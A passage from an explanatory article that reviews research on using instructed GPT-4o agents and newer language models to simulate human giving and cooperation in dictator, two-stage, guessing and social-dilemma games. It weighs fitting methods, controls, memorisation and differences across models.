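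The agents do barely better than the even split on the dictator games, even though the search adjusted nine numbers to match only six frequencies. Charness and Rabin's formula, with one ρ and one σ for everybody, is off by about 0.13 on the same choices.

The result for second players is the most impressive. The agents had never been fitted to two-stage games, yet they came within 15 points of the human frequencies, far closer than an even split would. The second player's decision also most resembles a dictator's, since nobody moves after her. Across both roles, the agents beat the uninstructed model in 31 of 40 decisions.

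### Eight games that nobody had played

Charness and Rabin's games have been in print for more than twenty years, so Manning and Horton also made up eight new ones. They recruited 494 people online, and each person played three of the eight games. Each game had three players. After everyone had chosen, one player was picked at random, and that player's choice determined what all three were paid. In one game, for example, a player could take $1 and give the others 75 cents each, or take 50 cents and give them $1 each. The researchers registered the design and the agents' nine numbers before collecting any human choices, so they couldn't adjust the agents afterward.

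The error was 0.206 for the three agents, about a fifth lower than the 0.259 for GPT-4o without instructions. The agents did at least as well as the uninstructed model in five of the eight games.

People were fairly evenly divided in seven of these games and unanimous in the eighth. A prediction of an even split in every game would be off by 50 points in the unanimous one, but its average error would still be below the agents' 0.206 unless the other seven games were, on average, more than 16 points from an even split. That prediction may well have beaten the agents, but Manning and Horton don't report the comparison.

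They ran a control to check that the improvement didn't come simply from trying many instructions and keeping the best. They repeated the whole procedure with three scales unrelated to money: how much the agent likes the television comedy *New Girl*, how passionate it is about taxidermy, and how well it swims. No combination of these matched the human dictators better than the uninstructed model did. In the new three-person games, the error was 0.264, slightly higher than with no instructions.

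The control shows that a long search won't succeed with just any instructions, but it doesn't show that efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion are the right motives. An instruction about swimming is irrelevant to GPT-4o's choice, so the search had almost no useful instructions to choose from. A more demanding control would use relevant instructions from a rival theory, such as caring only about the worst-off or wanting to beat the other player. It could also include an agent told to choose at random.

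### Memory and motives

The most common objection to such simulations is that the model may remember the original experiment. Horton and colleagues accept that Charness and Rabin's article is almost certainly in the training data of all four models. They reply that if the models were reciting its results, they would reproduce them without instructions, which they don't. They add that remembering general patterns is not a problem, because a model that has learned what a solution is, rather than the solution to one game, can solve new games.

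The first reply is convincing for uninstructed models. Instructed agents don't need memory in the six dictator games either, because an agent told to care only about the total payoff just has to add two pairs of numbers. The worry about memory is stronger for the two-stage games. Instructions don't determine what a first player should do there, because that depends on how the second player will respond, and the article that describes the games also reports what people did. Manning and Horton's agents cut the uninstructed model's error by two-thirds for first players and by half for second players, but by only a fifth in the new games. Memory could explain that pattern, but so could the uninstructed model's smaller initial error in the new games, or the extra player.

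Manning and Horton have much stronger evidence for games of strategic guessing than for dictator games, where they relied on eight hand-picked games. They generated 883,320 variants of the guessing games, drew 1,500 at random and had more than 4,000 people play them. Agents instructed to reason a certain number of steps ahead predicted these people's choices better than uninstructed models or standard game theory did. Few if any of the variants could have been in the training data, and because the 1,500 were drawn at random, the results support conclusions about the whole set.

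Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence about why people give because, as Manning and Horton point out, many different instructions can produce the same behavior. Their study and the one by Horton and colleagues both used GPT-4o and the same six games, but the best-fitting groups differed. One had 10 percent fairness agents, while in the other, one agent out of three had the highest possible inequity aversion. Horton and colleagues don't conclude from their mixtures that human dictators are a mixture of these types. They write that "for now, that inference is too strong," because nobody knows why a given instruction improves the fit. Manning and Horton are a little more hopeful. They suggest that if an instruction fits people well across a wide range of related settings, which would have to be broader than these six games, the theory behind it may explain a good deal about them.

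The simulations are more useful for prediction. A language model can read a new fact in the instructions, such as that the players are friends, and respond to it, whereas a two-person formula can't account for that fact until someone adds a term for it and estimates the term from data. Horton and colleagues also say that Charness and Rabin's formula is useless with more than two players, but this applies only to the two-person version, and the general version covers any number.

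### Models of 2026

Both papers are dated 2026, but the models they tested as dictators are from 2024. Horton and colleagues expect their results to go out of date and have released software that lets anyone rerun the experiments on a newer model.

Newer models differ greatly from one another. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including a dictator game, in April 2026. The newest models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main results concern cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperation rates of models given no instructions about motives ranged from 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play once.

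Affonso describes a steep decline across generations of OpenAI's models, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but these are the company's smallest models, and GPT-5.4 was back at 48.4 percent. The figure for Google's models rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers therefore can't apply the proportions of agents that Horton and colleagues found for GPT-4o to other models, and would have to fit them again for each one.

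The last round of a repeated game is the most relevant to dictator games, because nobody can punish a player afterward. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth and final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. Gemini's earlier cooperation looks strategic, much as a generous ultimatum offer may come from fear of rejection.

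It isn't obvious that a model should give what people give. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports what people consider appropriate when a model plays the dictator game or the ultimatum game on someone's behalf. People thought a model deciding alone should be neither ungenerous nor too generous, and they had no objection to a model that rejects unfair offers.

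The dictator game remains a standard test, but some versions can't separate the motives. The version in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (November 2026) has the dictator divide a fixed sum, so it can't show whether a model would give up equality for a larger total.

In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts published the most direct test of whether instructed motives carry over from one game to another, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They wrote 24 descriptions of agents that differ in how much they care about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. The agents answered 15 standard sets of questions for measuring preferences, including Kerschbamer's lists and tasks from Bruhin and colleagues. They also played three games in which private gain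 conflicts with the good of the group.

A player in such a game may hold back because she is selfish, expects others to hold back, or doesn't think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the agent's preferences together with its decision-making habits, including how heavily it discounts later rounds, how often it considers only the current round, and how prone it is to repeat its last action or choose at random.

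The preferences inferred from the games broadly matched the descriptions, though the match varied with the motive, the model and the game. A model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. But the preferences measured with the standard questions did not consistently predict what the agents did in the games.

Blanco and colleagues found much the same with people, whose α and β, estimated in two simple games, predicted little of what they did in most others. Manning and Horton's agents did better when they moved from dictator games to two-stage games, but that is a smaller change. The two-stage games last one round and offer two options at a time, whereas an agent sharing a common resource over many rounds has to guess what the others will do, and an instruction to care about fairness doesn't tell it what to expect.
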